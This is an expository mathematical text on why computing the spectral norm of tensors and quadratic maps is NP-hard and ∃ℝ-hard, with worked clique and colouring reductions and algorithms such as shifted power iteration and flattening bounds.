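In the graph with five edges, the vector (1, 0, 1, 1)/√3 also reaches the norm, because {1, 3, 4} is a triangle. So does any vector that keeps squared weight 1/3 on each of vertices 1 and 3 and splits the remaining 1/3 between vertices 2 and 4, which may share a group because no edge joins them.

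As with any order-3 tensor, fixing one vector leaves a matrix problem. Here the fixed unit vector y has one coordinate for each edge, and the matrix has entries y_ij/√2 at the edges and 0 elsewhere. The difficulty lies in choosing y, which gives the weights of the edges. In the example, y = (1, 1, 1, 0)/√3 gives 1/√6 times the adjacency matrix of the triangle (the matrix with a 1 for each pair of neighbours). The largest eigenvalue of that adjacency matrix is 2, so the norm is 2/√6 ≈ 0.816.

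A graph with several cliques can produce several peaks. One example is a graph made of a triangle and a separate edge, with no edges joining the two. Spreading u equally over the two ends of the separate edge gives an output length of 0.707, and spreading it equally over the triangle gives 0.816. If a share t of the squared length of u is on the triangle, the largest possible squared output length is (2/3)t² + (1/2)(1 − t)². This falls from 1/2 at t = 0 to 2/7 at t = 3/7, then rises to 2/3 at t = 1, so every path from the lower peak to the higher one passes through a point where the output length is at most √(2/7) ≈ 0.535.

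For large cliques, the norms are close together. A clique number of 100 gives 0.99499 and 101 gives 0.99504, so the reduction requires computing the norm very precisely and leaves open how well a fast algorithm could approximate it.

### Hillar and Lim's tensors

The reduction through E has a technical flaw because the inputs to a decision problem must be rational, but E's entries 1/√2 and most of the thresholds √(1 − 1/l) are irrational. Hillar and Lim avoid both problems by adding a constant that moves the threshold to 1.

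On the unit sphere ‖u‖⁴ = 1, so adding (1/l)‖u‖⁴ to the quartic form raises its maximum by 1/l. The new maximum is

M_l = 1 + 1/l − 1/ω(G),

which is at least 1 exactly when l ≤ ω(G). The tensor A_l produces this quartic form as the squared length of its outputs. It has two kinds of slices:

- There are l slices equal to (1/l)·I, where I is the identity matrix. Each gives the output ‖u‖²/l, and the l squares add up to ‖u‖⁴/l.
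- For every edge there are two identical slices, with 1/2 in positions (i, j) and (j, i). Each gives the output u_iu_j, and the two squares add up to 2u_i²u_j².

Repeating a slice takes the place of multiplying it by √2, and the l copies of (1/l)·I take the place of a single slice I/√l. All entries are now 0, 1/2 or 1/l. The spectral norm is

‖A_l‖ = √(1 + 1/l − 1/ω(G)).

For the triangle with the extra edge, A₃ has 3 + 8 = 11 slices of size 4×4. The norm is 1.080 for l = 2, exactly 1 for l = 3 and 0.957 for l = 4.

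A graph with v vertices has at most v(v − 1)/2 edges, so for l ≤ v the tensor A_l has at most v² slices and v⁴ entries, and a computer can write it down in polynomial time. G has a clique of size l if and only if ‖A_l‖ ≥ 1. This is a many-one reduction from the clique problem, so deciding whether a tensor's spectral norm is below 1 is coNP-hard.

The spectral norm allows a different vector for each index, while the clique formula uses the same u twice. Hillar and Lim close this gap with the fact that they credit to He, Li and Zhang: for symmetric matrices A₁, …, A_m, the maximum of Σ (uᵀA_kv)² over unit vectors u and v does not change if we require u = v. The fact is true, but the proof they print for it has a mistake. It takes the function

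f(u, v, w, x) = Σ (uᵀA_kv)(wᵀA_kx),

treats it as the multilinear form of a symmetric order-4 tensor, and applies Banach's theorem. But f is generally not symmetric, even for a single identity matrix. In that case f = (u·v)(w·x). With u = v = (1, 0) and w = x = (0, 1), its value is 1. Exchanging v and w gives 0.

If f were symmetrised, Banach's theorem would apply to the symmetrised tensor, but that tensor may have a smaller norm than f. The slice-by-slice proof for maps with several outputs proves the fact without an order-4 tensor, because Σ (uᵀA_kv)² is the squared length of the vector with coordinates uᵀA_kv. Every slice of A_l is symmetric, so the proof covers Hillar and Lim's tensors, and their theorem holds.

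### Symmetric order-3 tensors

The tensor A_l is symmetric in only two of its three indices. The problem is no easier for fully symmetric tensors, which correspond to cubic forms with one output, because a simple construction turns any quadratic map into a cubic form.

Let B be a quadratic map from n inputs to m outputs. In n + m variables, define the cubic form

p(x, y) = y · B(x, x).

We want its maximum over all x and y with ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² = 1. Suppose that ‖x‖² = β and ‖y‖² = 1 − β. Since B is quadratic, shortening a unit vector x to length √β multiplies B(x, x) by β. Shortening y multiplies p by √(1 − β). The largest value for this β is therefore β√(1 − β) · ‖B‖. To find the best β, take the square β²(1 − β). Its derivative 2β − 3β² is zero at β = 2/3, where

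β√(1 − β) = 2/(3√3) ≈ 0.385.

So the best vector has two thirds of its squared length on x and one third on y, and

max p = 2/(3√3) · ‖B‖.

By Banach's theorem, max p equals the spectral norm of the symmetric order-3 tensor of p, so computing the spectral norm of a symmetric tensor is at least as hard as computing the norm of a quadratic map.

Nesterov worked with the stability number α(G), the size of the largest stable set. Stable sets are the cliques of the graph that has an edge exactly where G has none, so the theorem of Motzkin and Straus applies to them as well. The map with one output x_ix_j for each non-edge has norm √((1 − 1/α(G))/2). Multiplying this by 2/(3√3) and rearranging gives Nesterov's theorem:

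√(1 − 1/α(G)) = 3√(3/2) · max Σ x_i x_j y_ij,

where the sum runs over the pairs i < j that are not edges and the maximum over unit vectors (x, y).

A graph with two vertices and no edge gives a simple check of the equation. Its stability number is 2, so the left side is √(1/2). The cubic form is x₁x₂y₁₂, whose maximum is 1/(3√3), so the right side is 3√(3/2)/(3√3) = √(1/2).

Nesterov's paper and de Klerk's survey *The complexity of optimizing over a simplex, hypercube or sphere* (2006) both give the constant as 3√3 instead of 3√(3/2). With 3√3, the right side of the test would be 1, which √(1 − 1/α) never reaches. Lim found the error using a graph with three vertices and one edge, and gave a corrected statement with a full proof in *Self-concordance is NP-hard* (2013). The mistake doesn't affect the hardness result, since a wrong constant only rescales the thresholds.

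Lim also gives the version for cliques, in which the sum runs over edges instead of non-edges. For the triangle with the extra edge, the cubic form has eight variables, four for vertices and four for edges:

p = u₁u₂w₁₂ + u₁u₃w₁₃ + u₂u₃w₂₃ + u₃u₄w₃₄.

By the formula, its maximum is √(2/3) / (3√(3/2)) = 2/9. This is attained at u₁ = u₂ = u₃ = √2/3 and w₁₂ = w₁₃ = w₂₃ = 1/3, with the other two variables at 0. The squares add up to 3 · 2/9 + 3 · 1/9 = 1, and each of the three nonzero terms of p is 2/9 · 1/3 = 2/27, so p = 2/9.

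As with x₁x₂x₃, the nonzero entries of the symmetric tensor are 1/6. Multiplying by 6 gives a tensor S that contains only zeros and ones, with norm

‖S‖ = 2 · √((2/3)(1 − 1/ω(G))).

In the example this is 4/3. (Lim sets the entries to 1 but leaves out the factor 6, which Hillar and Lim include.)

The values of ‖S‖ for different clique numbers are mostly irrational. Hillar and Lim prove hardness by asking whether such a number is an eigenvalue of S, so they allow inputs that contain a square root. For the spectral norm, a rational threshold between two neighbouring values is enough. A clique number of 2 gives ‖S‖ ≈ 1.155 and a clique number of 3 gives 1.333, so a graph has a triangle exactly when ‖S‖ ≥ 1.2. The squares of the values for clique numbers l − 1 and l differ by 8/(3l(l − 1)), so the number of decimals needed in the threshold grows only logarithmically with l. For l = 100, the threshold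 1.62475 works. Deciding whether ‖S‖ ≥ α is therefore NP-hard for symmetric order-3 tensors with rational α, again by a strict reduction.

### Nonnegative entries

These tensors have only nonnegative entries. For such a tensor T, replacing every coordinate of u, v and w by its absolute value never lowers |T(u, v, w)|, since |T(u, v, w)| is at most the sum of the terms t_ijk|u_i||v_j||w_k|. An algorithm can therefore ignore vectors with negative coordinates, and then no terms of the sum cancel. Computing the norm is still NP-hard, so the hardness doesn't depend on cancellation between positive and negative terms.

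The problem is also hard for sparse tensors with small entries. The symmetric tensor S contains only zeros and ones, and each edge variable w_ij occurs in a single monomial. In the example, 24 of the 512 entries are 1. For a graph with v vertices and e edges, S has 6e ones among its (v + e)³ entries, so the share of ones shrinks rapidly as the graph grows.

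## Which other questions about tensors are hard, and how hard?

The clique reduction concerns the largest singular value of a tensor. Deciding whether a given number is an eigenvalue or a singular value is also NP-hard, even when the number is 0. The array of a quadratic map B with as many outputs as inputs has the eigenvalue 0 exactly when B(x, x) = 0 for some nonzero x. Gaussian elimination answers the corresponding question for a linear map, but Hillar and Lim prove that the quadratic question is at least as hard as deciding whether a graph's vertices can be coloured with three colours so that neighbours differ.

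### Eigenvalue 0 and three-colouring

The three colours are the complex cube roots of 1, which are 1, α = −1/2 + (√3/2)i and α² = −1/2 − (√3/2)i. Each vertex k gets two unknowns, x_k for its colour and y_k for 1/x_k. One further unknown z is shared by all vertices. Every vertex contributes three equations:

x_k y_k = z², y_k z = x_k², x_k z = y_k².

If z = 0, these equations make every x_k and y_k zero. So any nonzero solution has z ≠ 0, and we can rescale it to make z = 1 because all terms have degree 2. Then y_k = x_k², and the first equation becomes x_k³ = 1, so every vertex has one of the three colours.

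An edge between vertices j and k contributes the equation

x_j² + x_j x_k + x_k² = 0.

Multiplying the left side by x_j − x_k gives x_j³ − x_k³, which is 0 because both cubes are 1. If the colours differ, x_j − x_k is not 0, so the left side is 0. If the colours agree, the left side equals 3x_k², which is not 0. So the edge equation holds exactly when the two ends have different colours.

We split each x_k and y_k into real and imaginary parts and keep z real, so that all the unknowns are real. A graph with v vertices and e edges then gives 6v + 2e real equations in 4v + 1 unknowns. An eigenvalue problem needs as many equations as unknowns, so Hillar and Lim add 2v + 2e new unknowns and one equation, which sets the sum of their squares to 0. Over the real numbers, this makes each new unknown 0.

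Their example is the graph on four vertices with every edge except {2, 4}. It gives 24 + 10 + 1 = 35 equations in 35 unknowns, and the coefficients form a 35×35×35 array. Up to scaling, the system has six nonzero real solutions, one for each 3-colouring of the graph. Vertices 1 and 3 can take two different colours in six ways, and vertices 2 and 4 must both take the third. Adding the edge {2, 4} adds two equations and leaves no nonzero real solution, because four vertices that are all neighbours need four colours.

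So 0 is an eigenvalue of the tensor exactly when the graph has a three-colouring, which makes it NP-hard to decide whether 0 is an eigenvalue of a real order-3 tensor. The result holds for both the Euclidean sphere and the ℓ³ sphere, because the right-hand side of the eigenvalue equation is zero at λ = 0 in both cases.

### Approximating and counting eigenvectors

The three colours are far apart in the complex plane, so even a rough eigenvector is enough to recover a colouring. Hillar and Lim measure the error of an approximate eigenvector by comparing the ratios of its coordinates with the true ratios. If every ratio is off by less than 3/4, dividing the coordinates by z gives estimates of the colours. The real part of a colour is 1 or −1/2, so the estimate's real part is above 1/4 for the colour 1 and below 1/4 for the other two. Those two have imaginary parts of about 0.87 and −0.87, and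 an error below 3/4 can't change the sign, so they can be distinguished by sign.

We can then check the colouring edge by edge. If the graph has a three-colouring, this procedure finds one. If it has none, the check fails whatever vector the algorithm returned. A polynomial-time algorithm that always approximated an eigenvector to within 3/4 would therefore decide three-colouring. Unless P = NP, no such algorithm exists, and so there is no PTAS either. This result concerns eigenvectors for a given eigenvalue, here 0, and doesn't limit how well an algorithm can approximate the spectral norm.

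Up to scaling, the real eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0 correspond one to one to the three-colourings of the graph. Counting three-colourings is complete for #P, the class of problems of counting the certificates for an instance of an NP problem, so counting the real eigenvectors of a tensor is #P-hard. Cartwright and Sturmfels's formula counts complex eigenvectors, and only for generic tensors, so it doesn't solve this problem.

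### Singular values

For an order-3 tensor T to have the singular value 0, there must be nonzero vectors u, v and w with

T(·, v, w) = 0, T(u, ·, w) = 0, T(u, v, ·) = 0.

To encode a graph with s vertices, Hillar and Lim let v and w each hold a full copy of the 2s + 1 unknowns x_k, y_k and z. The slices of T supply the equations T(·, v, w) = 0:

- s(2s + 1) equations of the form v_a w_b − v_b w_a = 0 make w a multiple of v.
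- 3s equations make each x_k a cube root of 1.
- s equations, one for each vertex, add up the edge equations at that vertex. The sum is 3x_k² times the number of neighbours with the same colour, so it is 0 only if there are none.

With four vertices, the array has size 52×9×9. The vector u must satisfy 18 linear equations in 52 unknowns, which always have a nonzero solution. So 0 is a singular value with complex vectors exactly when the graph has a three-colouring. Doubling each dimension of the array gives the same result for real vectors.

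Any other rational number σ is a singular value of T exactly when 1 is a singular value of T/σ, so it is enough to consider σ = 1. For this case, Hillar and Lim reuse the tensors A_l from the clique reduction. The norm of A_l is 1 when l = ω(G) and below 1 for every larger l. Therefore ω(G) is the largest l for which 1 is a singular value of A_l, and it can be found by testing each l up to the number of vertices.

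### Symmetric tensors

The array from the colouring equations is not a symmetric tensor. The cubic form y·B(x, x), which relates the norm of a quadratic map to the norm of a symmetric tensor, doesn't help here because 0 is always one of its eigenvalues. Its gradient is zero whenever x = 0.

Hillar and Lim instead take Nesterov's symmetric tensor and ask whether each possible value of its norm is an eigenvalue, starting from the largest, but one such question is enough. For the clique version S, let λ_l = 2√((2/3)(1 − 1/l)), which is the norm of S when ω(G) = l.

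If G has a clique of size l, let x equal √(2/(3l)) on each of the clique's vertices, √(2/(3l(l − 1))) on each of its edges, and 0 elsewhere. This unit vector is a stationary point of the form, with eigenvalue λ_l. If G has no such clique, the norm of S is below λ_l, so λ_l can't be an eigenvalue.

For symmetric tensors of order 4, the reduction does not need the irrational numbers λ_l. By the same argument, the tensor of the polynomial 2Σ u_i²u_j², summed over the edges of G, has 1 − 1/l as an eigenvalue exactly when G has a clique of size l. It is therefore NP-hard to decide whether a given rational number is an eigenvalue of a symmetric order-4 tensor.

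### Rank-one approximation and rank

The squared distance from a tensor T to its best rank-one approximation, the closest single product of vectors, is ‖T‖_F² − ‖T‖². For example, the triangle with an extra edge and the cycle of length four both have four edges, so both give a tensor S with 24 ones. The squared distance is 24 − 16/9 ≈ 22.2 for the first and 24 − 4/3 ≈ 22.7 for the second. Since ‖T‖_F² is easy to compute, an algorithm that found the best rank-one approximation would also give the spectral norm, so finding it is NP-hard. It stays NP-hard for symmetric tensors, where by Banach's theorem the three vectors can be equal.

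With two or more products, a best approximation may not exist at all. The form x₁²x₂ has rank 3, yet

((x₁ + εx₂)³ − x₁³)/(3ε) = x₁²x₂ + εx₁x₂² + ε²x₂³/3

is a combination of two cubes and comes as close to x₁²x₂ as we like when ε is small.

Tensor rank is also NP-hard to compute. In 1990, Johan Håstad showed how to turn any logical formula with n variables and m clauses of three variables each into a tensor that has rank at most 4n + 2m exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. He proved this for rational numbers and for finite fields. The rank can depend on which numbers are allowed. Hillar and Lim construct a 2×2×2 tensor with integer entries that has rank 2 if the vectors may contain √2, but a higher rank if all coordinates must be rational. They also point out that Håstad's proof uses only the rules of arithmetic in a field, so it covers the real and complex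 numbers too.

### Nonnegative quartic forms

A quartic form q is at most γ on the unit sphere exactly when γ‖x‖⁴ − q(x) is nonnegative for every x. Proving an upper bound on a quartic form is therefore the same as proving that another quartic form is nowhere negative. For the clique form,

(1 − 1/l)‖x‖⁴ − 2Σ x_i²x_j² ≥ 0 for all x

holds exactly when G has no clique larger than l. Deciding whether a quartic form is nonnegative is therefore coNP-hard, which makes it NP-hard in the looser sense that Hillar and Lim use.

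Hillar and Lim's own proof starts from copositive matrices, which are symmetric matrices A with yᵀAy ≥ 0 for every vector y without negative coordinates. Katta Murty and Santosh Kabadi proved in 1987 that recognizing them is NP-hard. Substituting y_i = x_i² turns yᵀAy into the quartic form Σ a_ij x_i²x_j², which is nonnegative everywhere exactly when A is copositive. (Hillar and Lim claim that the array they write down for this form is symmetric. It isn't, but symmetrizing it leaves the form unchanged.) Deciding whether a quartic form is nonnegative everywhere is therefore NP-hard, and by Qi's eigenvalue test, so is finding the signs of a tensor's eigenvalues.

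### The nuclear norm

The nuclear norm ‖T‖_* is the smallest possible sum of the absolute values of the weights when T is written as a weighted sum of outer products of unit vectors. For a matrix, it is the sum of the singular values.

The spectral and nuclear norms are dual to each other. Let ⟨T, X⟩ be the sum of the products of matching entries of T and X. If P is the product of unit vectors u, v and w, then ⟨P, X⟩ = X(u, v, w), which is at most ‖X‖ in absolute value. So ⟨T, X⟩ ≤ ‖T‖_* for every X with ‖X‖ ≤ 1, and some such X gives equality.

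For example, let T have the entry 1 in positions 112, 121 and 211 and zeros elsewhere. It is a sum of three products of coordinate vectors, so its nuclear norm is at most 3. Let X have the same entries as T, except for −1 in position 222. The form of X is 3x₁²x₂ − x₂³, which is twice the form with norm 1/2 discussed earlier, so X has spectral norm 1. The nuclear norm of T is then at least ⟨T, X⟩ = 3, so it is exactly 3. This lower bound depends on knowing the spectral norm of X.

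Friedland and Lim proved in a separate paper that a polynomial-time algorithm for a norm yields one for its dual norm. Computing the nuclear norm of real tensors, exactly or to arbitrary accuracy, is therefore NP-hard for every order from 3 up.

They also look for special order-4 tensors that might be easier. Grouping the indices of an order-4 array in pairs turns it into a matrix, and they require this matrix to be symmetric and positive semidefinite (to have no negative eigenvalue), with no negative entries. The spectral norm is NP-hard even then. Their tensor for a graph G is the product of the array E with itself, summed over the edges:

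a_ijkl = Σ over edges of E_ij E_kl,

where E_ij stands for the entry in the slice for that edge. At unit vectors x, y, u and v, the multilinear form of this tensor is the inner product of E(x, y) and E(u, v). It is at most ‖E‖², with equality when both pairs of vectors reach the norm of E, so the spectral norm is ‖E‖² = 1 − 1/ω(G).

Friedland and Lim state the same result for the nuclear norm of these special tensors. However, their proof relies on duality, and computing one norm from the other may require values for tensors outside the special class.

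A density tensor can describe the state of several quantum particles. Friedland (2025) shows in *Tensors, Entanglement, Separability, and Their Complexity* that the state is unentangled exactly when a version of the tensor's nuclear norm equals 1. Checking this condition is NP-hard in general.

### Hyperdeterminants and other conjectures

A square matrix has the singular value 0 exactly when its determinant is 0. The hyperdeterminant is the corresponding polynomial for tensors, and it is 0 exactly when the tensor has the singular value 0 with complex vectors. Arthur Cayley found it for 2×2×2 arrays in 1845. Even the 2×2×2×2 hyperdeterminant has 2.9 million terms.

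Hillar and Lim conjectured in 2013 that deciding whether the hyperdeterminant is 0 is NP-hard. The colouring reduction for the singular value 0 doesn't settle the question, because its arrays have the wrong shape. An l×m×n array has a hyperdeterminant only if each dimension is at most the sum of the other two minus 1, but the example with four vertices gives a 52×9×9 array, and 52 exceeds 9 + 9 − 1 = 17. Hillar and Lim also proved that a system of 3n bilinear equations in three vectors of length n is NP-hard to solve, but the coefficients of that system don't come from a single tensor.

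Another polynomial, the combinatorial hyperdeterminant, extends the usual formula for the determinant as a sum over permutations. Alexander Barvinok showed that deciding whether this hyperdeterminant is 0 is NP-hard for tensors of order 4. Hillar and Lim also conjectured that no algorithm computes the rank of every tensor over the rational numbers, and that least-squares problems with bilinear equations are NP-hard to approximate.

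### The existential theory of the reals

NP-hardness gives only a lower bound on a problem's difficulty. The complexity class ∃ℝ, named after the existential theory of the reals, describes the difficulty of the norm question more exactly. It contains the decision problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes all of NP, and every problem in it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. It is not known whether ∃ℝ is larger than NP.

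Majumdar argues in a preprint that deciding whether ‖T‖ ≥ α is ∃ℝ-hard for symmetric tensors of order 4. The main step turns a system of equations zᵀQ_i z = 0, with symmetric matrices Q_i, into a quartic form:

p(z) = B‖z‖⁴ − Σ (zᵀQ_i z)², with B = 1 + Σ ‖Q_i‖_F².

On the unit sphere, p(z) is at most B, with equality exactly when every equation holds. It is also at least 1, because |zᵀQ_i z| ≤ ‖Q_i‖_F, so |p(z)| = p(z). The spectral norm of the tensor of p is therefore at least B exactly when the equations have a nonzero solution.

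The single equation x² − y² = 0 gives B = 3 and p = 3 − (x² − y²)² on the unit circle, so p reaches 3 at (1, 1)/√2. The equation x² + y² = 0 also gives B = 3, but p = 2 everywhere on the circle.

The remaining step is to show that such systems of equations are ∃ℝ-hard to solve. Majumdar starts from the question of whether a polynomial of degree at most 4 has a zero with all coordinates between −1 and 1. The preprint takes the ∃ℝ-hardness of this question as an assumption and refers to earlier literature for it. A standard argument supports the assumption:

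1. Extra variables turn any system of polynomial equations and inequalities into quadratic equations.
2. If the system has a solution, it has one whose coordinates are at most 2^(2^k), where k is polynomial in the input size.
3. The variables t₀ = 1/2, t₁ = t₀², t₂ = t₁² and so on reach 2^(−2^k) after k steps. Multiplying the unknowns by t_k therefore brings the solution into the range from −1 to 1, and the equations remain quadratic.
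4. The sum of the squares of all these quadratic polynomials has degree 4, and it is 0 exactly when all of them are.

The preprint has a gap in the next step, which turns the polynomial of degree 4 into homogeneous quadratic equations. This step uses a variable x₀ to make all terms the same degree and a new variable u_ab for each product v_a v_b of old variables. The equation u_ab = v_a v_b has terms of degree 1 and 2, so a solution no longer satisfies it after rescaling to length 1. We can repair this by replacing the equation with x₀u_ab = v_a v_b and adding u_ab² + r_ab² = x₀², where r_ab is a new variable. The added equation rules out nonzero solutions with x₀ = 0.

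The norm question is in ∃ℝ, although Majumdar doesn't claim this. The question is whether there are real vectors with u·u = v·v = w·w = 1 and T(u, v, w) ≥ α, which is a system of polynomial equations and one inequality. With the repair, the question is also ∃ℝ-hard, and therefore ∃ℝ-complete. Majumdar knows of no earlier paper that states the hardness result for the spectral norm.

The preprint covers tensors of order 4 and higher, whereas a quadratic map has an array of order 3. An identity of Lagrange closes this difference. It gives

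‖Q‖_F²‖z‖⁴ − (zᵀQz)² = Σ (Q_cd z_a z_b − Q_ab z_c z_d)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of different positions (a, b) and (c, d) in the matrix, each pair counted once. The right side is the squared length of a quadratic map. Stacking these maps for all the matrices Q_i gives one quadratic map whose squared norm is Σ ‖Q_i‖_F² exactly when the system has a nonzero solution, and is smaller otherwise. A few extra outputs of the form c‖z‖² can make the threshold rational. Deciding whether the largest output of a quadratic map reaches a threshold is therefore ∃ℝ-hard too.

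These results apply only to exact thresholds. Consider the system

2x₀x₁ = x₀², x₀x₂ = x₁², x₀x₃ = x₂², …, x₀x₁₀ = x₉², x₁₀² = 0.

This system has no nonzero solution. But if x₀ = 1, x₁ = 1/2, and each later value is the square of the one before, the first ten equations hold and x₁₀² is only 2^(−1024). The norm of the corresponding order-4 tensor therefore falls short of B by less than 10^(−616), although the system has only 11 variables. The gap between solvable and unsolvable systems depends on the system and can be this small, although Majumdar describes it as a constant.

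This example also shows why a solution may not serve as a short certificate, because each additional variable doubles the number of digits needed to write the solution down. If we need the norm only to a number of digits that is polynomial in the input size, we can round the best vectors and use the rounded vectors as a certificate, so that version of the question is in NP.

### Upper bounds without short proofs

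Suppose an engineer needs a guarantee that the outputs of a quadratic map stay shorter than α for all inputs in the unit ball. The guarantee is the statement ‖T‖ < α. An ideal proof format would have three properties:

- A computer can check any proof in polynomial time.
- No false bound has a proof.
- Every true bound has a proof whose length is at most some fixed power of the input size.

No such format exists unless NP = coNP. A graph G has no clique of size l exactly when ‖A_l‖ < 1, so a short proof of this bound would give every such graph a short certificate that it has no clique of size l. Deciding whether a graph has no clique of size l would then be in NP. Since this problem is coNP-complete, NP would equal coNP.

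The argument applies to any sound proof format that can be checked quickly, including algebraic certificates, records of an exhaustive search and formal derivations checked by a proof assistant. If NP and coNP differ, every such format leaves infinitely many true bounds without a short proof, because finitely many exceptions could be added to the format as a list. Many individual bounds do have short proofs, such as 1/(3√3) for x₁x₂x₃.

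For these tensors, if ‖A_l‖ ≥ 1, then G has a clique of size l, and listing its vertices proves the bound. Proving that the norm is exactly 1 also requires proving that G has no larger clique.

Nor does the difficulty come from bounds that are true by a vanishing margin. If G has no clique of size l, then

‖A_l‖ ≤ √(1 − 1/(l(l − 1))),

which is below 1 by at least 1/(2l(l − 1)). For l = 100, this margin is about 0.00005. Much looser bounds have short proofs. For example, ‖T‖ is never more than ‖T‖_F, which takes only arithmetic to check. For the triangle with the extra edge and l = 4, this gives √5 ≈ 2.24, while the true norm is 0.957.

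## What bounds can be computed, from below and from above?

NP-hardness rules out a fast algorithm that computes the norm of every tensor exactly, but fast algorithms can still compute lower and upper bounds on it. *From Reverse Detection–Estimation Gaps to Computational Lower Bounds for Norm Approximation* (Tang, Han and Zhang, 2026) calls a computed number a lower certificate if it never exceeds the norm and an upper certificate if it never falls below it. Every unit vector x gives a lower certificate, |T(x, x, x)|. A lower certificate can refute a claim that a polynomial map's outputs stay below some length, but it can't confirm one, because another unit vector may give a larger value. Some upper certificates come from relaxations, which replace the set of unit vectors with a larger set over which the maximum is easy to compute. Others come from an exhaustive search with a proven margin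 of error.

### Power iteration

For a symmetric matrix A, power iteration starts from a unit vector x, replaces it with Ax rescaled to length 1, and repeats. Each step stretches the component along the top eigenvector more than the others, so the method finds the eigenvalue of largest absolute value from almost every start, provided no other eigenvalue has the same absolute value. For a symmetric order-3 tensor T, the same method replaces x with T(x, x, ·) rescaled to length 1. If a step leaves x unchanged, T(x, x, ·) is a multiple of x, so x is an eigenvector.

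For the form x³ + 0.8y³, T(x, x, ·) is (x², 0.8y²). From the start (0.5, 0.866), the iteration runs as follows:

| Step | x | y | Value of the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.866 | 0.645 |
| 1 | 0.385 | 0.923 | 0.686 |
| 2 | 0.212 | 0.977 | 0.756 |
| 3 | 0.059 | 0.998 | 0.796 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 1.000 | 0.800 |

The iteration converges to (0, 1), where the value is 0.8, although the norm is 1, attained at (1, 0). Each step replaces the ratio r = y/x with 0.8r², so r grows whenever it is above 1.25, and here it starts at 1.73. Any start more than 51.3° from the x-axis leads to the lower peak, and these starts make up about 43% of all directions.

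Restarting from random vectors is the usual remedy. It works well with two variables, where ten random starts all miss the higher peak only about once in 5,000 tries, but it can work badly with more. For x₁³ + 0.9(x₂³ + … + x₁₀₀³), each step squares the product of each coordinate and its weight, up to a common factor, so the iteration converges to the peak for the coordinate whose product is largest in absolute value at the start. It finds the peak of height 1 only if |x₁| is more than 0.9 times every other |x_i|, which happens for roughly one random start in fifty.

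The iteration may also never converge. For x₁x₂x₃, each step replaces x with the unit vector in the direction of (x₂x₃, x₁x₃, x₁x₂). Starting from (1, 2, 2)/3, it goes to (2, 1, 1)/√6 and then back, so the value of x₁x₂x₃ alternates between 0.148 and 0.136 and never approaches the maximum of 0.192.

Tamara Kolda and Jackson Mayo fixed this second failure in 2011 by adding a shift. They replace x with T(x, x, ·) + αx, rescaled to length 1, where α is a fixed number. The eigenvectors stay the same, because adding αx to a multiple of x gives another multiple of x. If α is at least twice the norm N, the value of the form never falls and the iterates approach eigenvectors. The proof uses the function f(x) = p(x) + (3α/2)‖x‖². Its gradient is 3(T(x, x, ·) + αx), so each step moves to the unit vector x′ in the direction of this gradient.

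1. The second derivatives of f form the matrix 6M_x + 3αI, where M_x is the matrix left after fixing one vector of T at x. In the unit ball M_x has no eigenvalue below −N, so 6M_x + 3αI has no negative eigenvalue and f is convex there.
2. A convex function lies above its tangent planes. Moving from x to x′ therefore raises f by at least ∇f(x) · (x′ − x). Among all unit vectors, x′ has the largest inner product with ∇f(x), so this amount is never negative.
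3. On the unit sphere f and p differ only by a constant, so p never falls. Since p can't exceed N, its values converge.
4. The gain in the second step of the proof equals ‖∇f(x)‖ · ‖x′ − x‖²/2, and ‖∇f(x)‖ is at least 3(α − N). The gains shrink to zero, so the moves do too, and every limit point is an eigenvector.

If the tensor has only finitely many eigenvectors, the shrinking moves force the iteration to converge to one of them.

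The condition α ≥ 2N involves the unknown norm N, but twice any upper bound on N is large enough. For x₁x₂x₃, the flattening bound of 0.236 (explained below) gives α = 0.471. With this α, the value starting from (1, 2, 2)/3 rises from 0.148 to 0.186 and then 0.191, approaching 0.192.

The shift can slow convergence. Near (0, 1) in the example x³ + 0.8y³, the plain iteration roughly squares the remaining error at each step, while the shifted one with α = 2 only multiplies it by about 0.71. The shifted iteration is also guaranteed to converge only to some eigenvector, not necessarily the one with the largest value. From (0.5, 0.866), it still ends at (0, 1) with value 0.8.

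For a tensor without symmetry, the alternating method updates each of the three vectors in turn, replacing it with the best choice given the other two, for example T(·, v, w) rescaled to length 1. The value never decreases. For a quadratic map B, the method alternates between setting y to the direction of B(x, x) and setting x to the eigenvector of the matrix B_y whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. Each step is optimal given the other vector. Hu, Jiang and Li (2023), in *Complexity and computation for the spectral norm and nuclear norm*, list five iterative methods of this kind. They note that these methods work well in practice and typically converge to local optima, but none guarantees a global optimum.

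### Frobenius, slice and flattening bounds

The simplest upper bound is the Frobenius norm ‖T‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For unit vectors u, v and w, T(u, v, w) is the inner product of T with the array of products u_i v_j w_k, whose squares add up to 1, so |T(u, v, w)| ≤ ‖T‖_F by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The tensor of x₁x₂x₃ has six nonzero entries, each 1/6, so this bound is √(1/6) ≈ 0.408.

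Flattening gives a better upper bound. Merging the indices j and k into one index turns an n×n×n array into a matrix with n rows and n² columns. The n² products v_j w_k form a unit vector, so the spectral norm of this matrix is at least ‖T‖. It can be larger, because it is a maximum over all unit vectors with n² coordinates, and most of these are not products of a v and a w.

For x₁x₂x₃, the flattened matrix has three rows. Each has two entries of 1/6, and no two rows have a nonzero entry in the same column. The matrix's spectral norm is therefore the length of one row, √2/6 ≈ 0.236, while the tensor's is about 0.192. Reshaped as a 3×3 matrix, the first row has nonzero entries only in positions (2, 3) and (3, 2), so it has rank 2 and isn't an outer product of two vectors.

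How large can the overestimate be? Let T₁, …, T_n be the matrix slices of T, where T_i comes from fixing the first vector at the i-th coordinate vector. Stacking the slices on top of one another gives a flattening Mat(T). For every unit vector z,

‖Mat(T) z‖² = Σ ‖T_i z‖² ≤ Σ ‖T_i‖².

Each slice is T with one vector fixed, so ‖T_i‖ ≤ ‖T‖. Therefore

‖Mat(T)‖² ≤ Σ ‖T_i‖² ≤ n‖T‖²,

and flattening overestimates by a factor of at most √n. The other two flattenings of an n×n×n array obey the same bound, by slicing along a different index.

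The slices also bound the norm directly. The largest ‖T_i‖ is a lower bound, and √(Σ ‖T_i‖²) is an upper bound. For x₁x₂x₃, every slice has norm 1/6, so the norm lies between 0.167 and 0.289.

The flattening and Frobenius bounds can exceed the spectral norm by a factor of order √n. The form ‖x‖²x₁ equals x₁ on the unit sphere, so its tensor has spectral norm 1. In n variables, its flattening has norm √((n + 8)/9) and its Frobenius norm is √((n + 2)/3). For n = 100, these are about 3.46 and 5.83.

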